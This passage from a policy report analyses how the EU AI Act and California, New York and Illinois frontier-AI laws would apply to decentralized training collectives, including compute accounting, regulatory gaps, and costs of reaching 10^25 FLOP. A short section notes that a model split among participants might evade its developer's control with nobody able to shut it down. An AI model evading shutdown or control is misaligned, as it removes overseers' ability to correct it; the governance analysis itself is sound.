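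Foreign residence protects individuals more reliably. The court in *Sarcuni* found it plausible that Bean was a partner but dismissed him because he had too little connection to California. Bean had discussed the business with Kistner and knew that Kistner had moved there, but that was not enough. A court's power over a partnership doesn't automatically extend to each partner. Someone who ran GPUs in another country and never dealt with anyone in California would have a similar defense.

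The hospital would probably sue whoever was identifiable, wealthy and within the court's reach. Samuels sued investment firms because Lido's founders were abroad or missing. In a token-funded run, the defendant could be a venture fund that had bought a large stake and talked publicly about helping to govern the network, even if it had never supplied a GPU or looked at the model.

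## Whom AI laws with compute thresholds would hold responsible

Lawsuits usually follow harm, but AI laws try to act earlier by giving developers duties, such as documenting a model or reporting a dangerous incident. The EU, California, New York and Illinois all use training compute to decide which developers have these duties. If a collective crossed one of their compute thresholds, a regulator would still have to work out who the developer was.

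| | EU AI Act | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible party | Provider | Frontier developer | Frontier developer | Frontier developer |
| Compute threshold (FLOP) | 10^23 as an indication, 10^25 for systemic risk | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Annual revenue needed for the heaviest duties | None | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| In effect | Since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2027, with audits from 2028 |
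| Largest fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

### How the EU identifies a provider

Under the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model is the "natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body" that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. This applies wherever the provider is based and even if it gives the model away. Uploading a model to a public download site counts as placing it on the market if the upload is part of a commercial activity.

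GPU contributors would rarely fit this definition. They help to develop a model, but someone else normally publishes it.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover models that different people or organizations develop for a collaboration or consortium, which then releases them. The provider is usually the coordinator, but it can be the collaboration or consortium itself, and the Commission decides case by case. The guidelines don't bind developers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

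This rule fits most of the collectives, because Prime Intellect, Nous Research, Covenant AI and Pluralis all coordinated their own runs. Covenant AI's unclear legal form probably wouldn't exempt it, since "other body" is broad enough to cover an unregistered community. Hugging Face wouldn't be the provider of the models it hosts, because under the guidelines the provider is the developer who uploads the model.

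The rule is harder to apply when one party coordinates a run and another publishes the result. Jacob Steeves and his team organized the Teutonic contest on Bittensor, but Dendrite Holdings published the winning model. Nous organized Consilience, and the Psyche Foundation published it. In both cases the Commission could reasonably hold either party responsible, although the choice matters less for Consilience because Nous and the foundation share some staff.

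A volunteer project might also argue that it isn't engaged in a commercial activity. CrowdGPT could make that argument more easily than a Bittensor subnet, whose miners and owner earn tokens they can sell.

### Which collective models the EU rules cover

The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Two of the collectives' models clearly exceed that compute threshold.

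| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of 10^23 | Most likely provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10^23 | 4.8 | Covenant AI |
| Consilience | 2.9 × 10^23 | 2.9 | Nous Research, or possibly the Psyche Foundation |
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10^22 | 0.6 | Prime Intellect, if the rules applied |
| Pluralis-8B | 3.1 × 10^22 | 0.3 | Pluralis, if the rules applied |
| Teutonic-I 10B | Unknown | Unknown | Steeves's team or Dendrite Holdings |

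Compute is only an indication. A model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP falls outside the rules in the exceptional case that it can't competently perform a wide range of tasks, and a model trained with less falls inside them if it can. Nous could argue that Consilience qualifies for this exception because it did no better than guessing on MMLU. But Consilience did much better on tests of everyday reasoning. The European Commission's examples of excluded models are also mostly specialized ones, such as systems that only transcribe speech or play chess, so a general language model that performs poorly is a less obvious candidate. Covenant AI couldn't make this argument because its model did well on MMLU.

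The two models may also have different deadlines. The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but providers of models already on the market by that date have until August 2, 2027 to comply. Covenant AI started training its model in September 2025, so it can't use the later deadline.

Consilience was still training around the cutoff. At a steady pace, it would have passed 10^23 FLOP in early June 2025, after about 420 billion tokens. If the copies that Psyche's clients downloaded during the run were public before August 2, Nous could argue that the model was already on the market. The guidelines treat a model as the same model throughout its development, so the later training wouldn't necessarily change the deadline.

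### What an open-source release excuses

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some duties, unless the model presents systemic risk:

| Duty | Ordinary provider | Open-source provider |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | Exempt |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | Exempt |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | Exempt |
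| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes |

To qualify, a provider has to publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use. The license must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model. A license that limited use to research or required large companies to pay would fail this test. The provider can include proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses.

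The provider also can't make money from access to the model. It may sell optional support, but it can't offer the model only on a website that charges users or shows them advertisements. Covenant-72B would probably qualify, since anyone can download it under a license that allows almost any use. Its miners received new tokens for their work, but users didn't have to pay for the model. The Commission doesn't discuss token rewards. It defines monetization so broadly that a subnet owner who profits when a free model raises the token's price can't be certain of the exemption.

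The paid model that Pluralis plans, whose weights nobody could collect, would not qualify because it would be neither open nor free. Its provider would owe all five duties if the model met the definition of a general-purpose model.

Outsiders can check only part of an open-source provider's compliance. The provider must publish the training summary, for which the Commission supplies a template, but it only has to have a copyright policy, which it could keep private. Covenant AI and Nous have both named their main datasets, which covers some of what a summary needs but doesn't show how they handled copyright owners' opt-outs. A technical report therefore isn't enough to establish that either provider has complied.

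### Systemic risk and the limits of advance notice

A provider loses the open-source exemption if its model presents systemic risk, which the EU AI Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 FLOP, about 20 times what Covenant-72B used. The provider of a model with systemic risk must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattacks. In a collective, that infrastructure could include machines belonging to people the provider has never met.

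The European Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. If a model is above the threshold, its provider can argue that it isn't dangerous, but the Commission won't accept planned safeguards as a reason to exempt it.

The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached the threshold or will reach it, which can happen before training ends. The Act assumes that developers allocate their computing power in advance and so can estimate the total early. Collectives that depend on donated computing power, as INTELLECT-1 did, often can't. Their coordinators would have to track the computation used during the run and notify the Commission once they knew the model would reach the threshold.

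### Counting the work of many machines

Splitting a training run among many owners doesn't reduce its total compute. For the 10^25 threshold, the European Commission says that the count for a model made by averaging or merging weights must include the compute used to train those weights. Peers in a DiLoCo run average the changes to their weights, so the coordinator would have to add up the compute they all used. The Commission also counts each operation equally, whatever the precision of the numbers.

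For the 10^23 level, the EU counts only compute that contributed directly to updating the model. This could matter for reinforcement learning. In INTELLECT-2, contributors' machines did about four-fifths of the computation by generating attempts at problems, while a trusted cluster updated the model. The compute used for the attempts probably wouldn't count toward 10^23, but it probably would count toward 10^25, because that total includes compute used to generate training data, even data that the developer later discards.

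However, the developer can leave out the compute used to generate data that it makes public. If volunteers generated a huge set of reasoning traces and the organizer published them, as Prime Intellect did with SYNTHETIC-2, the compute they used wouldn't count toward either level. The Commission allows this because developers may be unable to distinguish such data from other public text, but the exemption also lets a collective leave part of its compute uncounted.

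It is also unclear whether unused updates count toward the threshold. Covenant-72B had extra peers whose updates the system didn't combine, and counting their work would raise its total by about 44%. The Commission excludes failed experiments but includes discarded training data that the developer had to generate in order to select the best examples. The extra peers were partly spares and partly competitors for selection, so they don't fit clearly into either category. Counting them makes no practical difference for Covenant-72B, but it could determine whether a run close to 10^25 FLOP had crossed the threshold.

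Providers can use estimates they believe are accurate to within 30%. The two token counts for Covenant-72B differ by 12%, so the uncertainty in its total wouldn't be a serious problem. Teutonic-I's total is much harder to estimate, and its coordinator could get the missing figures from miners only by changing the rules for future contests.

### EU enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. Its powers include demanding documents, gaining access to a model for testing, requiring a provider to reduce risks and imposing fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). According to the guidelines, it can also make a provider recall a model from the market. Companies that build on a model can file complaints about its provider.

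These powers apply regardless of revenue. The maximum fine is the higher of 3% of turnover and €15 million, so a collective with no income could still face a large fine, though it could be hard to collect from an unregistered group with few assets.

The European Commission describes technical discussions with providers as its "first tool of choice" for checking compliance. This approach could work with Prime Intellect, Nous or Pluralis, whose staff are publicly known. It would be less useful with an open-source project run by an anonymous coordinator outside Europe. The open-source exemption removes the duty to appoint an EU representative, whom the Commission could otherwise contact. This gap in the law matters only if the coordinator is hard to find.

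A recall would also achieve little once people had copied open weights. Open models from ordinary companies have the same problem, but a collective adds to it because many contributors may have full copies before the release.

### Frontier developers and groups acting in concert

The American laws use a much higher threshold. California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The count includes the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other important changes. Covenant-72B's training compute was less than 0.5% of the threshold.

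A frontier developer is a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" such a model and has used, or intends to use, that much compute. Because the definition includes initiating training, a collective's organizer who launched a run on other people's machines could be a frontier developer without owning a GPU. The law could also apply before the run reached 10^26 operations if the organizer intended to reach that number.

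The organizer might argue that only the contributors used the compute. That defense seems weak if the organizer chose the model and directed the work, as Covenant AI did. It would be stronger for someone who only published training software that others used to start their own run.

California's act doesn't define "person", so whether it covers an informal group would depend on the state's wider law. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* defines the term to include partnerships, associations and any "group of persons acting in concert", and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same phrase. In those two states, a collective could be a frontier developer even if it had never registered as a company or chosen a leader.

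Neither law defines acting in concert. Peers in a run like Covenant-72B would have a hard time denying that they do it, since they train the same model, follow a common schedule and combine their updates. Teutonic's miners could more plausibly deny it because they compete and work separately, although each winner knowingly builds on the previous winner's work. Someone who only holds a token and doesn't know what a subnet is training would fit the ordinary meaning of the phrase even less.

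Even if a group counts as a person, the laws don't specify which member must publish its documents or report an incident, or how members would divide a fine. A court could apply partnership law to the fine, but it would still have to decide who belonged to the group. These omissions would matter most for a collective with no obvious coordinator.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in New York, though it exempts accredited colleges in the state that are doing academic research on AI models. A single contributor with a GPU in New York might be enough to bring a collective's model under the law. A collective could exclude machines in New York, but preventing New Yorkers from running a model with open weights would be much harder.

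### Why a collective could avoid most of the American duties

Most of the demanding duties apply only to large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. These developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which include a model helping someone build a biological weapon or carrying out a deadly cyberattack without human oversight. They must also send regulators summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

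Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the governor signed the law on July 6, 2026, and it was the first state law to require such audits.

No company behind the main collectives is known to have that much revenue. Prime Intellect reports the most, at more than $100 million a year. Its investors include Nvidia's investment arm, but Nvidia's revenue would count only if one company controlled the other or someone else controlled both.

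Bittensor shows how high the revenue test is for a token network. It creates 3,600 TAO a day. At $285 each, the price shortly after Covenant AI announced its exit, a year's supply would be worth:

3,600 × 365 × $285 ≈ $375 million

Even the whole network's new tokens would therefore be worth less than $500 million at that price, and thousands of separate people and firms may share them. It is also unclear whether newly created tokens count as revenue. A subnet could train a very large model on hardware that miners paid for and have almost no revenue of its own.

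The calculation becomes harder if the whole group is the developer. Suppose a cloud company with $2 billion in revenue lends GPUs to a collective that is otherwise poor. The company doesn't control the others, so it isn't their affiliate. But if it is a member of the group, a regulator could argue that its revenue is part of the group's revenue. The New York and Illinois laws don't settle this. If the regulator won, one rich member could make the whole group subject to the heavier duties.

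A smaller frontier developer still has some duties in all three states:

- It must publish a short report when it releases a frontier model, including a way to contact the developer and the model's intended uses.
- It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California, or 72 hours in New York and Illinois. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.
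- It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

But the main civil penalties for breaking these rules apply only to large developers. A collective below the revenue limit could be required to report an incident but face none of those penalties if it didn't. New York and Illinois also don't let private individuals sue over violations of these laws, though victims could still sue under other laws.

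New York originally used compute to identify large developers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the 2026 amendment replaced that test with one based on revenue. The compute test could have covered a collective with little income, so the change matters more for token-funded projects than for the biggest AI companies, which have plenty of compute and revenue.

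This gap is partly deliberate. California's lawmakers wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and they wrote that less prominent developers might need further legislation later. They probably weren't thinking of a group with frontier-level compute but little revenue. California must review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and consider, among other factors, whether outsiders can verify who is covered. The state could use that review to propose a second test based on compute or spending.

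Whistleblower protections are similarly limited. California and Illinois protect a frontier developer's employees who work on safety risks, whatever the developer's revenue. These protections probably wouldn't cover a volunteer or miner who noticed something dangerous during a run, because that person wouldn't normally be an employee.

Giving contributors access to the weights would not usually count as a release, because all three laws exclude sharing a model mainly for its development. A coordinator could therefore send them copies without first publishing a report. In a permissionless run, this could give many strangers an unfinished frontier model. Publishing the weights for anyone to use would clearly be a release.

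### When contributors take turns

These laws are least clear about who is responsible when different people train the same model one after another. In the EU, someone who modifies another provider's model normally becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Covenant-72B, a third is about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, enough to train it on roughly 370 billion more tokens. The new provider would have to document only the changes.

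If a modifier can't find out or estimate the original compute, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model and 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for one with systemic risk.

The one-third rule leaves a gap just below 10^25 FLOP. Suppose one group trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and publishes it, and a second group independently adds 2 × 10^24. Training the new version took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in total, but the second group added less than a third, so it wouldn't normally become the provider. The first group never crossed the threshold and had no control over what the second group did. The Act presumes that the new version has systemic risk, but it is unclear who would have to notify the Commission.

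A longer chain could start from a much smaller model. If the first model took 10^23 FLOP and each contributor added exactly a third of the compute already used, the 17th contributor would take the total past 10^25 without anyone exceeding the one-third limit. That last contributor would have to add more than 3 × 10^24 FLOP, several times as much as the whole Covenant-72B run, so hobbyists couldn't easily avoid the law this way.

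The Commission could still close this gap without changing the Act. It treats one-third as only an indication of whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so it could decide that a smaller modification made someone a provider. The gap is also much smaller if the contributors planned the sequence together, because their coordinator would then probably be the provider of the whole project, as Steeves or his company might be for Teutonic.

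The American laws raise a different problem when one developer builds on another's model. Suppose the first uses 6 × 10^25 operations to train a model and the second later uses 5 × 10^25 to modify it. The combined 1.1 × 10^26 appears to make the result a frontier model, because the count includes both the original training and the changes. But the California and New York laws also cover a developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute, and the second developer could say that it used only 5 × 10^25.

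A regulator could argue that the second developer used all the earlier compute by starting from the finished weights. Illinois's definition supports that argument slightly better because it covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power" that meets the threshold. None of the three laws makes clear whether one developer's operations count toward another's total. If the two developers had planned the work together, New York and Illinois could instead treat them as a group and add up their compute.

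The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed in May, would have made clear that the original trainer wasn't the frontier developer of a version created by an unaffiliated person. The person who modified the model would have been responsible if they met the definition of a frontier developer for the new version. The final law omits this language, which wouldn't have settled whether the modifier had to count the original trainer's compute.

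### When nobody holds the whole model

The legal definitions would be easier to apply to a divided model like the one Pluralis proposes than to a chain of contributors. The EU's definition of a provider depends on developing a model and putting it on the market, and the American definitions depend on training a model or starting the training. A person can do any of these things without holding the complete weights.

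If a company organized the training of such a model and sold access to it over the internet, the company would be the most likely provider in the EU, because selling access this way counts as placing the model on the market. If the company then withdrew and the participants continued to train and sell the model together, they might become the provider as a consortium. In New York and Illinois, the participants could be a group acting in concert if they had used enough compute.

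The European Commission's guidance is less helpful once people modify the model. It suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding whether the original provider or someone else made a change. When the weights are split among participants, each controls only one slice, so nobody could make an ordinary modification alone. The Commission might instead have to look at who proposed the change or controlled the software.

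Enforcing the law would be much harder than identifying a responsible group. The Commission could test the model through the paid service that customers use, but it couldn't get a complete copy from any one participant. It could order the participants to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, but it's possible that no single participant could do either. A fine on one operator might not stop the others from running their parts of the model.

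The American laws would be even less effective if the group's revenue stayed below $500 million. The laws count a model evading its developer's control as a catastrophic risk if it could cause enough deaths or damage, but they require only large developers to have a plan for preventing that. The participants would have to report an incident in which losing control of the model killed or injured someone, but they wouldn't have to show in advance that they could shut the model down.

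## Whether a collective could cross the compute thresholds

No known collective has come close to the EU's threshold for systemic risk, 10^25 FLOP, or the American states' threshold, 10^26. A successor to Covenant-72B, the largest run whose total compute is known, would need about 21 times as much compute to reach the EU's threshold and 208 times as much to reach the American one.

A collective could reach 10^25 FLOP if someone paid for it. At late 2026 prices, renting the GPUs would cost roughly $20 million to $85 million, depending mostly on the type of chip and how much work the network wasted. Reaching 10^26 FLOP looks unrealistic for any network like today's.

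| Model | Type of run | Compute (FLOP) | Compared with 10^23 | Compared with 10^25 | Compared with 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | Collective | 3.1 × 10^22 | 3.2 times short | 325 times short | 3,250 times short |
| INTELLECT-1 | Collective | 6 × 10^22 | 1.7 times short | 167 times short | 1,670 times short |
| Consilience | Collective | 2.9 × 10^23 | Above | 35 times short | 350 times short |
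| Covenant-72B | Collective | 4.8 × 10^23 | Above | 21 times short | 208 times short |
| Marin 535B (planned) | One organization | 2.7 × 10^24 | Above | 3.7 times short | 37 times short |
| GPT-4 (estimate) | One company | 2.1 × 10^25 | Above | Above | 4.8 times short |
| GPT-5 (estimate) | One company | 6.6 × 10^25 | Above | Above | 1.5 times short |

The table leaves out INTELLECT-2, which started from an existing model, and Teutonic-I, whose total is unknown.

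### Marin and the frontier

Marin 535B shows how much compute an open project can get without pooling strangers' machines. Marin began at Stanford University in 2024, and its full-time engineers now work for a nonprofit called Open Athena. They publish their code, data and experiments while the model is still training, and outsiders can review the work. The project trains the model itself, on compute donated by the family foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) gave December 1 as the date pretraining would end.

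The model uses 23 billion of its parameters for each token. Huxiu's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, puts the planned total at about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP over roughly three months, on 11 Nvidia systems with 72 GPUs each, or 792 GPUs in all. Covenant-72B averaged about 195 active GPUs over a similar period. Marin has about four times as many GPUs and plans to use 5.6 times as much compute, so most of the gap comes from the number of GPUs and relatively little from Covenant AI's slower connections.

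The leading companies use far more compute. The table's estimates for GPT-4 and GPT-5 are Epoch AI's, as cited in Rahman (2026), *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* Some other models from 2025 used even more. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized runs, at up to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, used about 1,000 times less compute than models such as xAI's Grok 4, which implies a frontier of roughly 6 × 10^26 FLOP. If the frontier has since grown fivefold, its previous annual rate, the largest runs now use about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, more than 6,000 times as much as Covenant-72B.

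Companies could use more compute than collectives by linking their own sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run that trains a model with 4 trillion active parameters on 2,000 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, this would take 4.8 × 10^28 FLOP, 100,000 times Covenant-72B's total.

### How long growth would take

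Epoch AI found that the compute used in decentralized training had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20 times a year, against about 5 times a year at the frontier. The time a successor to Covenant-72B would need to reach a threshold depends on which rate applies:

years = ln(increase needed) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

If compute grows 20 times a year, reaching 10^25 FLOP would take ln(20.8) ÷ ln(20), or about 1.01 years. The dates below count from March 2026, when Covenant AI published its report.

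| Growth per year | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 times (Epoch AI's trend since 2020) | 1.0 years (March 2027) | 1.8 years (end of 2027) |
| 7 times (INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B) | 1.6 years (autumn 2027) | 2.7 years (end of 2028) |
| 5 times (the frontier's rate) | 1.9 years (early 2028) | 3.3 years (mid-2029) |

The middle row is a better guide than the first because growth had already slowed. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 and probably finished about 13 months later. That is growth of about 7 times a year, well below Epoch AI's average.

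The earlier growth was fast partly because it started from very little compute. If a 600,000-fold increase ended between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, it began at around 10^17 or 10^18 FLOP, which one modern data-center GPU can do within an hour. Researchers greatly increased their compute by moving from small experiments to servers full of H100s, but they can't repeat that move.

### Epoch AI's ceilings

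Epoch AI also asked how large these networks could become, starting from its estimate that the world's stock of AI chips was equivalent to 15.7 million H100s. The largest data centers had about 300,000 each, or less than 2% of the total. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in 100 days would take about 3,200 H100s running at INTELLECT-1's efficiency, so the world has far more hardware than a collective would need. But most of it belongs to companies that have their own uses for it, and a collective could get only a small fraction.

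Folding@home gives an upper limit for what volunteers could contribute. It peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second, and a 100-day run at that speed would total about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Alexander Long's paper on the No-Off Problem gave a peak half as high, which would put the total almost exactly at the EU's threshold. Both figures probably overstate what a training collective could reach. Folding@home reached its peak in 2020 because people wanted to help with coronavirus research, and 1.4 million of its more than 2 million devices were ordinary processors, not GPUs.

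Epoch AI used Bitcoin as its example of a network that pays its contributors. It multiplied the network's computing power by the cost of building each unit of it and got about $30 billion. The same money would buy an AI site of about one gigawatt, which could train a model using 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Like Long's Bitcoin comparison, this one compares only budgets, and no AI training token has a market close to the size of Bitcoin's.

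From these comparisons, Epoch AI concluded that runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger and that the current growth could last three to six years. These estimates are inconsistent, because if runs grow 20-fold a year, a 50-fold increase would take 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase 2.8 years. Growth of about 5 times a year fits the three-to-six-year estimate much better.

The ceilings also make it less likely that collectives will catch up with the frontier. Epoch AI calculated that catching up would take five and a half years if both trends held. But if decentralized runs hit the highest ceiling after 2.8 years, frontier runs would have grown almost 100-fold by then and would still be about 20 times larger than decentralized ones. Epoch AI thought it unlikely that collectives would gather frontier amounts of compute this decade.

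### No run has kept pace since March 2026

If the compute used by the largest collective run had grown 20-fold a year, it would have reached about 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP by early December 2026. Even at 5-fold a year, it would have reached 1.6 × 10^24. No known run since Covenant-72B has used more compute than Covenant-72B did. Pluralis-8B, which finished in June, used about a sixteenth as much.

Teutonic-I, the successor on the same Bittensor subnet, almost certainly used less too. Its best version won on August 1, after 60 days of the contest, according to Dendrite Holdings. Each winner normally trained a copy of the previous one, so the winners' work took place one after another. To match Covenant-72B in that time, they would have needed an average speed of:

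4.8 × 10^23 ÷ (60 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 9.3 × 10^16 FLOP per second

Each winning miner alone would have had to do more computing than the whole Covenant-72B network did at its peak. Only a starting model that had already had a lot of training could change this result.

Several projects have instead advertised models with around 100 billion parameters, more than Covenant-72B has, but with very little training. Macrocosmos trained Orion-100B on 1.1 billion tokens over about two days before stopping because of the cost. That took about 6.6 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/700 of Covenant-72B's total. Macrocosmos used 48 rented GPUs in five American data centers, so the run wasn't open to outside contributors.

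The blockchain company 0G had earlier trained a 107-billion-parameter model. CryptoDiffer's *0G Labs Begins Public Retrain of 107B Parameter AI Model* (2026) called it the largest decentralized AI model on record and said the company used standard internet connections. But 0G describes the training run as a proof of concept that lasted 4,000 steps on a small dataset, with the slow connection simulated in software. 0G started a public retraining in March 2026 and doesn't appear to have published a result.

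Jacob Steeves promised a trillion-parameter model for Bittensor, and BlockEden.xyz reported that the plan was to train it in about four weeks. If every parameter had been active and the model had been trained on as much text as Covenant-72B, the run would have taken 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold. Finishing in four weeks would have required about 45 times Covenant-72B's average speed.

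Teutonic-II, the model that Steeves's team prepared instead, is unlikely to get near 10^25 FLOP. greyAll lists about 7.3 billion active parameters for it, so it would have to train on about 228 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. The pool of text for testing Teutonic-I's challengers contained a little over 4 trillion tokens.

### How fast the Covenant-72B network really was

The Covenant-72B run averaged only about a fifteenth of the 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second that Epoch AI estimated for its network. At the estimated speed, the network could have reached the 10^25 FLOP threshold in about four months without adding machines.

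The settings in *Covenant-72B* make it possible to check the speed at full strength too, with rounds of about 1,270 seconds:

tokens per peer in one round: 192 passages × 2,048 tokens × 30 steps ≈ 11.8 million

compute for 20 peers: 20 × 11.8 million × 6 × (7.27 × 10^10) ≈ 1.03 × 10^20 FLOP

speed: 1.03 × 10^20 ÷ 1,270 ≈ 8.1 × 10^16 FLOP per second

Reaching Epoch AI's figure would have taken about 220 such peers, but an average of only 24 were active. One possible explanation is that Epoch AI used the chips' theoretical speed. A B200's rated peak for 8-bit arithmetic is roughly 4.5 × 10^15 operations per second, so about 195 of them would give almost 9 × 10^17 operations per second.

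| Speed | FLOP per second | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B's average | 6.1 × 10^16 | 5.2 years | 52 years |
| Covenant-72B with 20 peers | 8.1 × 10^16 | 3.9 years | 39 years |
| Epoch AI's estimate | 9 × 10^17 | 129 days | 3.5 years |

Epoch AI's forecast doesn't seem to depend on the higher figure, 9 × 10^17. Its lower limit for future growth is 30 times the size of the largest present networks, and this apparently comes from Folding@home's peak. Dividing that peak by 30 gives about 8 × 10^16, the same as Covenant-72B at full strength. If the higher figure is an error, it matters mainly to someone who reads it on its own and concludes that an existing network could cross the EU's threshold within months.

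### What 10^25 FLOP would cost

The price depends on which GPUs a collective uses. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put a B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November. The older H100 cost $2.74 an hour in transactions in mid-October and had a median advertised price of $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

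Covenant-72B's active peers used about 426,000 GPU-hours, which would cost around $4 million at the November price. A run 21 times as large with the same efficiency would need 8.9 million GPU-hours. Both figures include the work of peers whose updates the system never combined. The table also shows the cost if the system had combined every peer's updates, and the cost if the H100s ran as efficiently as INTELLECT-1's did across three continents.

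| Hardware and efficiency | GPU-hours for 10^25 FLOP | Price per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200s, as in Covenant-72B | 8.9 million | $9.52 | $85 million |
| B200s, with no unused work | 5.5 million | $9.52 | $52 million |
| H100s, as in INTELLECT-1 | 7.7 million | $2.74 | $21 million |

At the advertised H100 price, the last total would be $27 million. That may be too low, because INTELLECT-1 was a 10-billion-parameter model that fit easily on eight H100s, and a model worth training with 10^25 FLOP would be much larger.

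A centralized developer's costs support the lower part of this range. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the AI company Magic says it spent about $0.5 million on a run with around half the compute of GPT-3, and about $4 million on a run with ten times the compute of the first. GPT-3 took roughly 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, so at those rates a 10^25 FLOP run would cost Magic about $25 million to $32 million.

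Renting single GPUs from many places doesn't make a large run much cheaper, though the low hourly price lets more people take part. Macrocosmos points out that a participant can join its system with one A100, an older chip, for as little as $1.25 an hour. Renting 48 of them for two days would cost about $2,900, and at that rate 10^25 FLOP would cost about $44 million.

Multiplying these figures by ten gives about $210 million to $850 million for 10^26 operations, but only if a much larger network stayed equally efficient. Rahman simulated distributed training at different sizes and found that costs rise steeply with scale.

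### Whether Bittensor could pay

EconoTimes' *Bittensor (TAO) Near $153 as Price Stays Below Four Moving Averages* (2026) gives the price in early December, at which a year's supply of new TAO is worth:

3,600 × 365 × $153 ≈ $201 million

The miners' 41% share of that would be around $82 million, though this figure is rough because each subnet pays miners in its own token, and token prices vary. A single 10^25 run on B200s at Covenant-72B's efficiency would cost almost the same amount. Even the lowest cost estimate in the table would equal about a quarter of what all the miners earn.

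One subnet normally gets far less. Bittensor has 128 active subnets, according to BlockEden.xyz (2026), and if each got an equal share, its miners would receive about $640,000 a year. A popular subnet can earn many times the average. BlockEden.xyz calls the economics behind Covenant-72B "deeply subsidized", and Subnet 3 had money to spare during that run, when it burned half of its miners' rewards. But to pay for a run 21 times as large, investors in TAO would have to accept a large part of the network's spending going to one model.

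Bittensor's buying power has also fallen. At April's price of $285, one TAO would have bought about 46 hours on a B200 at Macrocosmos's mid-2026 rate. In December, one TAO bought about 16 hours. The two GPU prices come from different measures, but the direction is clear because TAO had become cheaper and B200s more expensive.

Token prices can rise just as quickly, and a successful run can help pay for the next one. According to BlockEden.xyz (2026), news of the Covenant-72B launch raised TAO from $180 to above $332 and the value of Templar's subnet past $550 million. At $332, a year's emissions would be worth about $436 million. But by December, TAO was cheaper than before the rally. Anyone funding a year-long run with token rewards would have to allow for price changes of this size during the run.

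### Finding enough contributors

A collective would have to pay enough to attract people who have the right hardware. At Covenant-72B's efficiency, reaching 10^25 in 100 days would take about 460 active peers with eight B200s each. Covenant AI averaged 24 active peers and still ran short at one point. At November prices, each peer would spend about $183,000 over the 100 days and receive tokens of uncertain value in return. Macrocosmos, which promotes a competing approach, says "almost no one can join" under Covenant-72B's hardware requirement.

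Consumer hardware is more widely available but much slower. Pluralis attracted more than 1,700 consumer GPUs to its 7.5-billion-parameter run in 2025. A more efficient successor to that run, Pluralis-8B, averaged about 9 × 10^15 FLOP per second over 40 days. At that speed, it would take 36 years to reach 10^25 FLOP. Reaching it in 100 days would take about 130 networks of the same size. Pluralis had a waiting list, so it could have grown somewhat, but nothing suggests that the list was long enough for it to grow 130-fold.

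Larger contributors are a more realistic source of compute. Twenty firms with 100 to 200 B200s each could supply about as much as hundreds of small peers, and the organizer would have fewer machines to coordinate. The project would still be a collective, but of small data centers.

### Engineering and lost efficiency

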